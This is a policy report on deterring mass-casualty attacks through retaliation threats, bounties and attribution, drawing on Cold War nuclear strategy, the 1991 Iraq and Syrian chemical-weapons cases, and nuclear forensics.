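# Deterring the misuse of mass-casualty weapons and technologies through retaliation, bounties and private enforcement

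## What a deterrent threat is and what it needs to work

A mass-casualty capability is a weapon, pathogen, software system or body of knowledge that lets its holder kill thousands of people or more. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar example, but biological and chemical weapons also qualify, and some uses of artificial intelligence may too. Governments mostly use export controls, inspections and secrecy to keep these capabilities from people who might misuse them. Other proposals are meant for the likely case that someone obtains them anyway, and would deter misuse by threatening to punish anyone who attempts it.

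The oldest of these proposals is the threat of retaliation, which American strategists worked out in detail for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. Others rely on private enforcement, which is detection, prosecution or punishment that parties other than the state carry out or finance. A government or a private fund can offer a bounty, which is a reward for information, evidence or a conviction concerning an offence, or the law can let private parties sue offenders or hunt them down. Threats and bounties both work by changing how a would-be attacker, or somebody close to him, weighs the likely gains and losses before the attack.

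### Deterrence, compellence and force

Deterrence discourages an act by changing what a person expects to come of it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to penalize whoever commits the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act too unlikely to succeed to seem worth trying, for example by stockpiling vaccine against a biological attack or keeping a strong garrison against an invasion. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how states prevent attacks on their allies, reports a view among classic theorists that denial is the more persuasive of the two. An enemy can see a garrison, but he has to guess whether the other side would carry out a punishment that risks a wider war. Most policies combine the two. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) gives the example of NATO in the Cold War, which had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw Pact and so relied on American nuclear weapons both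 to stop an invasion and to punish one.

Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop doing something he has already begun. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of that book, he explained that compellence differs from deterrence in timing and in who has to move first. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, but a compeller has to start something, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. He also has to specify how much the other side must do, since a demand to "go back" doesn't make clear how far. The United States moved from deterrence to compellence over Cuba in 1962, when its warnings against installing missiles failed and President Kennedy had to find a way to get them out.

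Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies in which the political scientist Alexander Downes concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Nobody can give an equally clear figure for deterrence, because an attack that didn't happen might not have happened even without a threat.

Prevention and incapacitation need no threat. Prevention destroys the capability before anyone can use it, for instance by bombing a weapons plant. Incapacitation disables the person, by prison or by death. Schelling classed both as brute force, which leaves the target no decision to make. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, points out that force works on floods and weeds as well as on armies, while the power to hurt works only on a victim with something to lose. One act can both incapacitate and deter, as when a prison sentence disables the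 convict and warns everyone else. Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, thought the warning was much more important for society.

### Mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction, two enemies rely almost entirely on the threat of punishment. Second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive a surprise attack and still hit back, make this possible. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a first strike. He defined a first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation, not merely to shoot first.

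His figures indicate how large a margin planners wanted. The United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He estimated that 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have killed over a third of its population and destroyed half of its industry. More than four in five could therefore fail or be destroyed on the ground, and enough would remain to carry out the threat.

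Suppose each of two rival governments values peace at 0, a successful disarming strike at 10, and the destruction of its own society at minus 100. If both have second-strike forces, an attacker gains 10 and then loses 100, which leaves it 90 worse off than if it had done nothing. Each government can work this out for itself and for its rival, so if both are rational, neither attacks. If neither has second-strike forces, striking first yields 10, while waiting yields 0 at best and minus 100 at worst. Even a government that wants nothing from its rival then has a reason to strike first if it suspects that the rival might. A force that can survive an attack therefore threatens the other side with retaliation and also lets its owner wait more safely.

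A country can own nuclear weapons and still be unable to retaliate after an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), against a widespread belief that nuclear weapons on both sides had more or less abolished war. He listed six things a retaliatory force must do: be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that such a bomber, even in a blast-proof shelter, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving on the ground.

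Writers disagree about when the condition first held. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates it from the late 1950s. A university teaching page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, describes a "delicate balance" until 1961, American superiority until 1967, and mutual deterrence only from 1968. The later date is more consistent with Wohlstetter's hurdles. American planners never relied wholly on mutual vulnerability. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson pairs assured destruction with "damage limiting", the ability to reduce the harm an enemy could do. The two aims conflict, since a state that could limit the damage well enough would have little to fear from retaliation.

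Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, with some 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, according to *World nuclear forces*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). AI has reopened the question of whether these states' second-strike forces will stay secure. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy said an attacker could defeat such a force by finding and destroying every weapon, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or building missile defences good enough to stop what is left. They doubted that AI would soon make the first possible, because seawater blocks most sensors, the hunted side would respond with decoys and jamming, and a single submarine that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads. They allowed that very fast progress could change this, and Pimpale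 argues that a large enough lead in AI would. Horowitz (2026) expects states that trust their second-strike forces to be less likely to automate them in ways that invite escalation at machine speed.

### Five premises for retaliation

The case for deterring mass killing by retaliation comes down to five premises.

1. **The attacker believes the threat.** The degree to which he does so is the threat's credibility.
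2. **The threatener can identify the culprit.** This is attribution: establishing who carried out or supplied an attack, firmly enough to act on it.
3. **The culprit values something that the threatener can reach.** It may be his life, his freedom, his money, his territory or his cause.
4. **Carrying out the threat does not do more harm than it prevents.**
5. **The threatener survives to act.** For a state this covers its chain of command as well as its weapons; RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* made the point that the system of control must outlive the attack it is there to deter.

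A threat deters only through what the attacker believes. An attacker who wrongly thinks that investigators can trace him will hold back as if they could, and a retaliatory force that nobody has heard of deters nobody. The other premises matter because attackers look for evidence of them and because bluffs are sometimes exposed. McNamara therefore asked for a capability that was both actual and credible. But evidence alone does not determine what an attacker believes. *What Deters and Why* cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a leading example of a government that went ahead despite strong signs that it would lose.

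Schelling added that a government cannot create a real commitment with words alone, or easily talk its way out of one. Most commitments also have unclear limits, so an opponent can erode them through steps that are each too small to trigger the response. This is less of a problem when the forbidden act is killing thousands of people, but it matters for threats against preparation, because there may be no sharp line between research and making a weapon.

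Premise 4 is the most problematic. Before an attack, a threat far out of proportion to the offence can seem easy to make, because if it works nobody ever has to carry it out. Once an attack has happened, the threat has already failed, and Morgan asks what purpose a nuclear response would then serve, particularly if the enemy could strike again. Cold War strategists gave the partial answer that a government under nuclear attack might lose control and retaliate whether or not it made sense. Schelling answered that a reprisal cannot undo the attack but can leave the attacker with a net loss, and so discourage the next attack.

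How much harm the threat prevents depends on how often it fails. Suppose that each attack would kill 10,000 people and each retaliation 200,000. If the threat stops nine of ten would-be attacks, deaths rise from 100,000 to 210,000, but if it stops 99 of 100, they fall from a million to 210,000. An attacker can make the same calculation, and if he concludes that retaliation would hurt the threatener more than it helped, premise 1 fails along with premise 4.

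### The expected-cost inequality

Most of this fits into one line. A threat of punishment holds an attacker back when, by his own estimates,

chance of identification × chance of punishment × loss > gain

where the chance of punishment is the chance that it follows once the threatener knows who did it. Premise 2 supplies the first term and premise 3 the loss. Premises 4 and 5 bear on the chance of punishment, and premise 1 is the reason for using the attacker's estimates and nobody else's.

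Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished. If he has a 0.7 chance of being identified and, once identified, a 0.5 chance of being punished, his expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35. This is well above his gain, so he holds back. The chance of identification would have to fall to 0.2 before his expected loss only equalled his gain. An attacker who valued the same loss at 5 would attack even if he were certain to be identified and punished. Some people would put too low a value on every loss the threatener could impose, for example because they expect to die in the attack. They make up the undeterrable residual, those who would commit mass killing whatever punishment they faced.

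Under the formula, doubling the loss makes up for halving the chance of punishment, but people do not seem to behave that way. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review of research on sanctions and crime, concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. Morgan reads the evidence the same way and applies it to cyber attacks, which he blames more on the low odds of capture than on mild penalties. This research deals largely with ordinary crime, and how far it applies to mass killing is uncertain, but it does not support using a harsher threat to make up for weak attribution.

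The loss must also depend on the act. As Schelling noted, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the assurance that stopping will prevent the shot. If the attacker in the example thinks he has a 0.3 chance of suffering the same loss even if he doesn't attack, the threat adds only 35 − 30 = 5 to his expected loss from attacking. That is less than his gain of 10, so he goes ahead. The gain also depends on what he expects to happen if he waits. An attacker who expects to lose 30 by waiting gains 40 by acting, which exceeds the expected loss of 35. *What Deters and Why* traces the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 to this kind of fear, in that case of losing a client state.

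Denial lowers the attacker's expected gain, which is the other side of the inequality. The fuller version in the overview article *Deterrence theory* multiplies the gain by the attacker's chance of success. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) likewise treats denial as lowering the chance that an attack succeeds and punishment as raising its cost. For the attacker who values the loss at 5, the original chances give an expected cost of 1.75. Defences that cut his chance of success below 17.5 percent would bring his expected gain below that cost and deter him, which no increase in the certainty of punishment could do.

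### What a bounty needs

A bounty has premises of its own, and they concern a different person.

- Someone outside the plot, or wavering within it, knows about it.
- A reward can reach that person safely.
- Somebody can check the report.
- Somebody will put up the money.

A potential informer weighs expected gains against expected harm, much as the attacker does. Suppose the reward is worth 50 to her and she thinks she has an 80 percent chance of receiving it, so its expected value is 40. If her former friends found out, they would do her harm worth 200. She puts the chance of that at 10 percent, so the expected harm is 20 and she reports. If the chance of exposure rises to 30 percent, the expected harm is 60 and she keeps quiet. Raising the reward would help, but so would keeping her identity secret or making the payment more certain, and these may cost less.

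An informer who has taken part in the plot must also believe that talking will not send her to prison. Schelling said that offers of amnesty or safe passage to rebels often fail unless somebody makes them credible. Morgan would aim the threat of prosecution at people on the edge of a plot, those who provide money, supplies or transport, because they are easier to catch and to persuade to cooperate. He thought assurances against arrest could also be valuable, but found it hard to describe a convincing one. He also warned that governments and voters may not tolerate deals with people who have helped terrorists.

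Reports need to be checked because rewards attract false accusations as well as true ones. Possible sources of the reward money include governments, private donors and, in a scheme proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, fines that offenders' insurers pay.

Bounties do not depend on premise 3 the way retaliation does. A report made before an attack lets the police seize the material and arrest the plotters, however little they fear punishment. Bounties can also strengthen the threat of punishment, because a report made after an attack raises the chance of identifying the attacker. Threats cannot influence the attacker who values his loss at 5, but they may influence his supplier, landlord or brother.

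### Four kinds of misuser

Strategists developed deterrence theory for states, and Sin (2024) reviews later efforts to extend it to terrorists and other non-state actors. Sin calls for more precision about whom a threat is meant to influence. The rest of this report uses four kinds of potential misuser as test cases.

States come closest to meeting the theory's assumptions. They have territory, populations and leaders who want to stay in power, so premise 3 usually holds. Morgan also expected a government to be able to tell which nuclear power had attacked it. Premises 4 and 5 are the problem, because a state can hit back.

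State-backed groups get weapons, money or shelter from a government that may deny knowing about them. The sponsor has plenty to lose, so the difficulty is proving its link to the group.

Independent groups have no such patron. Morgan doubted that threats could influence terrorists who do not fear death and have none of a state's accumulated assets at risk. But a group includes different kinds of people, and Dunn (2007), in *Deterrence Today*, divided al-Qaeda into its leadership, its operational planners and operators, and their "aiders and abettors", and considered how to influence each separately. The helpers may have businesses, families and bank accounts to lose, and they are also the most likely to have something to sell to anyone offering a bounty.

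Lone individuals, such as a laboratory worker with access to a dangerous pathogen, have no sponsor to threaten and perhaps no accomplice to bribe. A threat can target only the person's own life, liberty and property. A bounty depends on a colleague, supplier or relative having noticed something odd.

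## Threats of retaliation against states

Retaliation should work best against states, so threats against them are the fairest test of the first premise, that the attacker believes the threat. American presidents warned Iraq in 1991 and Syria from 2012 not to use chemical weapons. Iraq held back, but Syria used them anyway, for reasons that are less obvious than they seem.

### What makes a threat credible

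A threatened government can consider whether the other side is able to carry out the threat, whether it has enough at stake to want to, how it has behaved before, and what it would lose by backing down. Political scientists call these capability, interest, reputation and commitment.

Capability includes having a response that a leader would be willing to order. Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, used this argument in August 2026 to call for more options for limited nuclear use. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports him saying that strategic strikes could bring losses far greater than the dispute was worth or, more plausibly, could lead political leaders to refuse to order them. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff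 Merkley, objected that weapons leaders see as more "usable" make nuclear war more likely. Both sides may be right, since a threat that is easier to carry out is also more credible.

A state has a clear interest in avenging its own cities, but its interest in avenging an ally's is less clear. In 2007, Dunn found some doubt in Japan about the American nuclear guarantee, particularly in ambiguous or marginal scenarios. A state can make up for weaker interest by committing itself in ways that would make staying out difficult or humiliating. During the Cold War, the United States placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe and gave its allies a part in planning their use. France took a smaller step in March 2026, when President Macron offered to station parts of its nuclear air force temporarily in allied countries but kept the decision to fire for the French president alone.

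Scholars disagree most about reputation. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, and concluded that they looked at the current balance of power and interests and paid little attention to past behaviour. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) used statistical analysis and found that countries that had backed down faced more challenges afterwards. The two findings are compatible if a reputation for weakness invites challenges but matters less once a serious crisis has begun.

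### Calculated ambiguity

A state that wants to deter a chemical or biological attack can say in advance how it would respond, or it can use calculated ambiguity. This means deliberately leaving an adversary unsure how severe the response would be, and in particular whether it would be nuclear.

Suppose a government would gain 40 from a biological attack and expects to lose 30 from a conventional reprisal. If the victim has promised to respond only with conventional weapons, the gain exceeds the loss, so the government attacks. If the victim has made no such promise, and the government sees a 5 percent chance of a nuclear reprisal that would inflict a loss of 1,000, its expected loss rises to 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 30 = 78.5, and it doesn't attack. A small chance of a very large loss can therefore deter an attack without anyone promising nuclear war. But the 5 percent is the attacker's own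 estimate. If it puts the chance at 0.5 percent instead, its expected loss is just under 35, which is less than its gain, so it attacks.

A vague threat makes it harder for an opponent to work out what would trigger retaliation and stop just short of it. The main drawback, which the political scientist Scott Sagan described in *The Commitment Trap* (2000), is that a president who has hinted at nuclear retaliation may feel bound to carry it out if the hint fails to deter, even if he never intended to, in order to keep later threats credible.

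Most of the nuclear powers accept that risk. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) collects official texts from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Britain describes itself as "deliberately ambiguous" about when, how and at what scale it would use nuclear weapons. France has never defined the "vital interests" it would defend with them, and Macron argued in March that a rigid guarantee to allies would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. Russia says retaliation is inevitable but leaves its scale, time and place uncertain. China instead promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, which rules out a nuclear reply to a biological or chemical attack, and it presents this predictability as a contribution to stability.

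### What nuclear states now threaten

American policy in late 2026 rests on an older document. The Pentagon chose this year to conduct a narrower "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, in which administrations usually set out when they might use nuclear weapons. The last formal review dates from 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2026). But Colby told senators in March that the first Trump administration's declaratory policy, what the government says publicly about nuclear use, was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change.

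The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, which Colby endorsed, limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" in defence of the vital interests of the United States, its allies and its partners. These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian populations, on infrastructure, and on the systems that warn of a nuclear strike. A biological or chemical attack that killed thousands of people would fit this description, though the policy sets no number of deaths and does not promise a nuclear reply. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept the option of using nuclear weapons first after a non-nuclear strategic attack, although its goal was to move towards declaring that they exist solely to deter nuclear attack.

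The United States also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. This seems to protect a compliant state even if it released a pathogen, but in 2010 the Obama administration reserved the right to adjust the promise if the biological threat grew. The 2018 version of this reservation, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*, refers more broadly to the evolution and spread of "non-nuclear strategic attack technologies".

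Other governments set different conditions for nuclear retaliation. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to any weapon of mass destruction used against it or its allies. France would defend its vital interests against any form of aggression by a state, nuclear or otherwise. Britain makes non-nuclear states a promise similar to the American one, but reserves the right to review it if chemical or biological weapons, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", make that necessary.

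None of the five has explicitly extended its nuclear threat to an attack that uses AI. The British clause comes closest, and the American one could apply to the same attacks. Russia's conditions for nuclear use also include enemy actions against critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response, and an AI-run cyber attack might qualify. Because these policies depend mostly on the damage and who caused it, a state that used AI to design a pathogen would face the same threat as one that designed it without AI. However, the policies are addressed to states. The United States separately warns that it will hold sponsors "fully accountable", but this warning applies to terrorists only indirectly, by threatening the governments that help them.

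### Iraq in 1991

In January 1991, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker carried a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein, which is reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. Bush wrote that the United States would not tolerate chemical or biological attacks or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that he would hold Saddam personally responsible for terrorism against any coalition country. If Saddam ordered such acts, the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" and he and his country would "pay a terrible price". Aziz read the letter but refused to take it to Saddam, and brought home only his own account of the warning.

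Bush did not mention nuclear weapons, but Baker used calculated ambiguity. He later wrote in his memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that a chemical or biological attack could bring nuclear retaliation, although Bush had already decided against it.

Iraq fired dozens of missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, all with conventional warheads, and used no chemical or biological weapons against coalition troops. It had used chemical weapons many times against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, so moral objections do not explain its restraint. Some of those involved credited the threat. Baker said that when interrogators asked Saddam years later why he had not used his chemical weapons, Saddam recalled the substance of the Geneva warning. Aziz told an American interviewer in 1996 that it had not been wise to use them against "such an enemy". When the interviewer asked whether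 he meant an atomic bomb, Aziz told him to draw his own conclusions. Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes both men. Both had an interest in crediting the threat, since Baker had delivered it and Aziz was explaining a defeat.

The records that American forces captured in 2003 complicate this account. A month before he invaded Kuwait, Saddam told his advisers that if things got difficult, the Americans or the British would use atomic weapons against him, and so would Israel. He added that chemical and biological weapons were all he had, and that he would have to use them. Iddon, in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, cites these recorded remarks as evidence of real fear. They are, but Saddam made them about six months before Bush's letter, and the fear did not stop him from taking Kuwait.

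An opinion article on the website of MTV Lebanon (2013) gives another account, in which Saddam kept his chemical weapons as a last resort, to deter the Americans or Israelis from using similar weapons and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. The coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, so the occasion to use them never arose. Saddam told his advisers that the strategy had worked, and an analysis from the Washington Institute reports that he thought these weapons had deterred the Americans from "going on to Baghdad". But Bush had other reasons to stop, including a United Nations mandate that covered only the liberation of Kuwait, so the halt does not by itself show that Saddam's weapons deterred the coalition.

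Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested several explanations for Iraq's restraint towards Israel against the captured records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played a minimal role. Practical obstacles may explain some of Iraq's restraint on the battlefield. Weeks of bombing had damaged Iraqi communications and supply lines, coalition troops had protective suits, and the ground war lasted about a hundred hours.

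The trump-card account fits the evidence best. It explains why Saddam did not use the weapons he had available, and it leaves a role for retaliation, because he would save his last weapon to prevent a nuclear attack only if he thought one possible. But it implies that the Geneva warning had little effect. The warning also clearly failed to protect Kuwait's oil fields. Bush had threatened the same "terrible price" for destroying them, and Iraqi troops still set fire to more than 600 wells. If Saddam believed the warning about chemical weapons but not the one about oil, he was relying on his own view of what each act would provoke.

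### Syria after the red line

In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line and change his calculus. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. The US government estimated that the attack killed 1,429 people and blamed the forces of President Bashar al-Assad. Obama prepared to strike, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval, which it looked likely to refuse.

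Before Congress could decide, Russia and the United States agreed a plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The threat had failed as a deterrent, but it helped force this concession. The article on MTV Lebanon's website, written during the disarmament, argued that deterrence and diplomacy would still be essential if the process faltered. The process did falter. Syria kept some of its sarin, and its forces also turned to chlorine, which the agreement could not remove because it has so many civilian uses.

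The fullest count is in *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. It identifies at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributes about 98 percent to the Assad government and the rest to the Islamic State group. Roughly 90 percent came after the Ghouta attack. In 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 85 attacks between August 2013 and February 2018, most of them by government forces. The totals depend on how much evidence a researcher requires, but both counts show that attacks continued for years after the disarmament deal.

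Obama's decision not to strike, which many people blame, may have taught Assad that American threats were empty, but it cannot fully explain why his forces kept using chemical weapons, because they continued after an American president did retaliate. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that the United States said the attack had come from. Assad's forces went on using chlorine. A year later an attack in Douma killed 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites connected with the chemical weapons programme.

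The size of the punishment seems to have mattered as much as whether Assad believed the threat. Syrian aircraft were flying from the damaged base again within a day or so. In Douma, the last rebel group agreed to leave within about a day of the chemical attack, giving the government a town it had besieged for years. If Assad expected to lose some aircraft and buildings but gain ground in a war for his survival, he could believe the threat and still attack. It also helped him that most chlorine attacks killed few people, which made each one a weak reason to go to war. This fits Schelling's point that an opponent can erode a commitment in small steps, and Obama's red line, set at a "whole bunch" of chemical weapons, left plenty of room for small attacks.

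Reports of chemical attacks almost stopped after the 2018 strikes, although the United States accused Assad's forces of one more chlorine attack in May 2019. Perhaps the strikes finally deterred him because three governments took part and fired more missiles than in 2017. Or he may have needed the weapons less, because by the summer of 2018 he had retaken most of the besieged areas where his forces had used them. His army fought a large offensive in Idlib province in 2019 and 2020 with hardly any reported chemical use, which is some evidence for deterrence, though not conclusive.

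### How researchers judge whether a threat worked

The absence of an attack is weak evidence that a threat of retaliation works if an attack was unlikely anyway. Suppose an analyst thinks a threat is equally likely to be fully effective or useless, and that the chance of attack without it would be 10 percent. An effective threat would always prevent an attack, but with a useless one there would still be no attack 90 percent of the time. If no attack follows, the analyst's confidence that the threat works should rise only from 50 percent to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53 percent. Had the chance of attack been 80 percent, that confidence should rise to about 83 percent. Judging whether a threat works therefore depends mostly on finding out whether anyone was about to attack.

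To judge whether a threat deterred an attack, historians check private records for whether leaders had plans or orders to attack, whether they discussed the threat, and whether anything changed after it arrived. The Wilson Center's *New NPIHP Documents Show Iraqi Responses to US Deterrence Signaling* announced the release of 26 translated documents from Saddam's government that bear on these questions. Even private remarks can mislead, since a dictator may be performing for his subordinates. The available archives are also unrepresentative. Researchers can read Saddam's because an invasion overthrew him, while a government that was deterred may survive and keep its records closed.

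The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), assembled 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, and judged that deterrence succeeded in 31. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the same cases in *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990) and rejected most of them, often because they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. The two pairs disagreed about how to read the history of each crisis, and no statistical method could settle that.

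Crisis data can also make deterrence look weaker than it is, a bias that James Fearon analysed in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). Governments that take a defender's threat seriously tend not to start a crisis. Those that do start one have usually already allowed for the threat and decided to go ahead.

Comparing one government's behaviour towards different opponents avoids some of these problems. Saddam repeatedly used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds, who could do little to hit back on a similar scale, but not against a coalition that included three nuclear powers. This contrast is better evidence for the deterrent effect of retaliation than his restraint after Baker warned Aziz in Geneva. It is still imperfect, because the coalition's troops were also much better protected against gas than Iranian infantry and Kurdish villagers were.

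## Finding out who carried out an attack

The second premise of retaliation is that the threatener can identify the culprit. This involves three questions: what the weapon was, who made or supplied it, and who used it. Each needs its own evidence, and investigators can answer one without getting far with the others. In September 2013, UN inspectors confirmed that the rockets used in the Ghouta attack had carried sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired them.

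After the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the sarin was most likely made with a chemical from Syria's stockpile. Chemists could compare the sarin with samples from that stockpile because Syria had declared it in 2013. The team needed other evidence, such as aircraft movements, to show who had dropped the sarin. Investigators of a nuclear or biological attack might have no such samples.

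### Nuclear forensics

A nuclear explosion leaves little doubt about what kind of weapon caused it. Nuclear forensics helps identify who made the weapon. Analysts study nuclear material that police have seized, or the signals and debris from an explosion, to work out where the material came from and what sort of device it was in.

After an explosion, investigators start by collecting debris. In the United States, an Army unit takes samples from the ground, using computer models of the radioactive cloud's drift to decide where to look. The models are inexact in the first hours, so the team may have to change its plan once it starts taking readings. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), the public summary of a restricted report, warned that poor samples hinder every later step. For instance, if a team collects too narrow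 a range of particle sizes, the scientists who reconstruct the device may start from false assumptions. Taking an Energy Department specialist along was optional at the time, but the committee wanted one to go with every team and choose the samples.

Laboratories then measure the isotopic composition of the debris, the proportion of heavier and lighter atoms of each element. Some isotopes decay quickly, so early measurements in the field can detect isotopes that would be gone by the time samples reached the more sensitive central laboratories.

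The explosion splits some atoms and transforms others, so analysts have to use these measurements to calculate what the bomb contained before it went off. Uranium isotopes indicate how highly enriched the fuel was, and plutonium isotopes indicate roughly how long the fuel had spent in a reactor. The amount of unburnt fuel suggests how efficient the bomb was, and so how skilled its designers were. A record of how fast the nuclear reaction developed would also help, but the American satellites that detect nuclear explosions cannot measure it.

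Finally, analysts compare the results with reference samples from known reactors, enrichment plants and stockpiles. Gaps in this collection can leave the source uncertain even when analysts find a match. Suppose ten stockpiles could have supplied a bomb, all equally likely at the outset, and analysts have samples from eight. The debris matches stockpile A and rules out the other seven. If each of the two unsampled stockpiles had a 5 percent chance of matching equally well, the probability that A was the source is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05), or 91 percent. But if the unsampled material came from plants much like A's, and each unsampled stockpile had a 50 percent chance of matching, the probability falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 50 percent, which is too low for any sensible government to launch a nuclear reprisal.

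The National Academies thought a complete worldwide collection was impossible, and also unnecessary because scientists who understand how a plant works can partly predict what its material will look like. They still recommended a programme to gather more foreign material and have weapons scientists and intelligence analysts study it together.

Even if the match were certain, it would answer only one of the three questions. If terrorists had stolen the material, the debris would lead investigators to the government that lost it.

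It is hard to know how well the United States could do this in practice. An earlier National Academies committee judged in *Nuclear Forensics: A Capability at Risk* (2010) that the country had substantial capabilities but not yet an operational programme. The work relied almost entirely on staff and leftover money from other programmes. One senior official told the committee that every agency wanted to buy forensic services as it needed them, though somebody had to build the capability first.

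The 2021 committee found better techniques, fuller databases and faster analysis, but still considered the programme short of resources in most areas. Funding had grown only until 2016. The first Trump administration then turned its attention from terrorism to competition with Russia and China, the Department of Homeland Security effectively gave up its coordinating role, and the Pentagon stopped paying for much of the research. The committee met only a few people who could describe what a working capability should look like. Several officials assured it that agencies would overcome the barriers to sharing secrets in a crisis, but it thought they were wrong to count on that. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum moved several of Homeland Security's duties to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, and the administration proposed a much larger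 budget there, so the capability may well have improved since.

### What past terrorist attacks suggest

Forensics provides little evidence of who used a weapon, so governments depend on police work and intelligence to identify the attacker. The National Academies did not assess these methods but thought they might be at least as important as laboratory analysis.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think these methods are good enough to deter a state from arming terrorists. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they examined whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and remain anonymous. They reasoned that a leader who didn't fear retaliation could attack directly, so he would use terrorists only if he expected to stay hidden. Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they studied conventional attacks. According to the Wilson Quarterly's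 *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, their sample included more than 18,000 incidents worldwide between 1998 and 2008.

The attribution rate rose with the number of deaths, from 40 percent for attacks that killed four people or fewer to 73 percent for those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, it was 97 percent, or 36 of 37. Lieber and Press think the rate rises because governments search harder after worse attacks. In their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they credit phone intercepts, informants, computer surveillance, routine investigation and tips from allies, and they expect the search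 after a nuclear attack to be larger than any before it.

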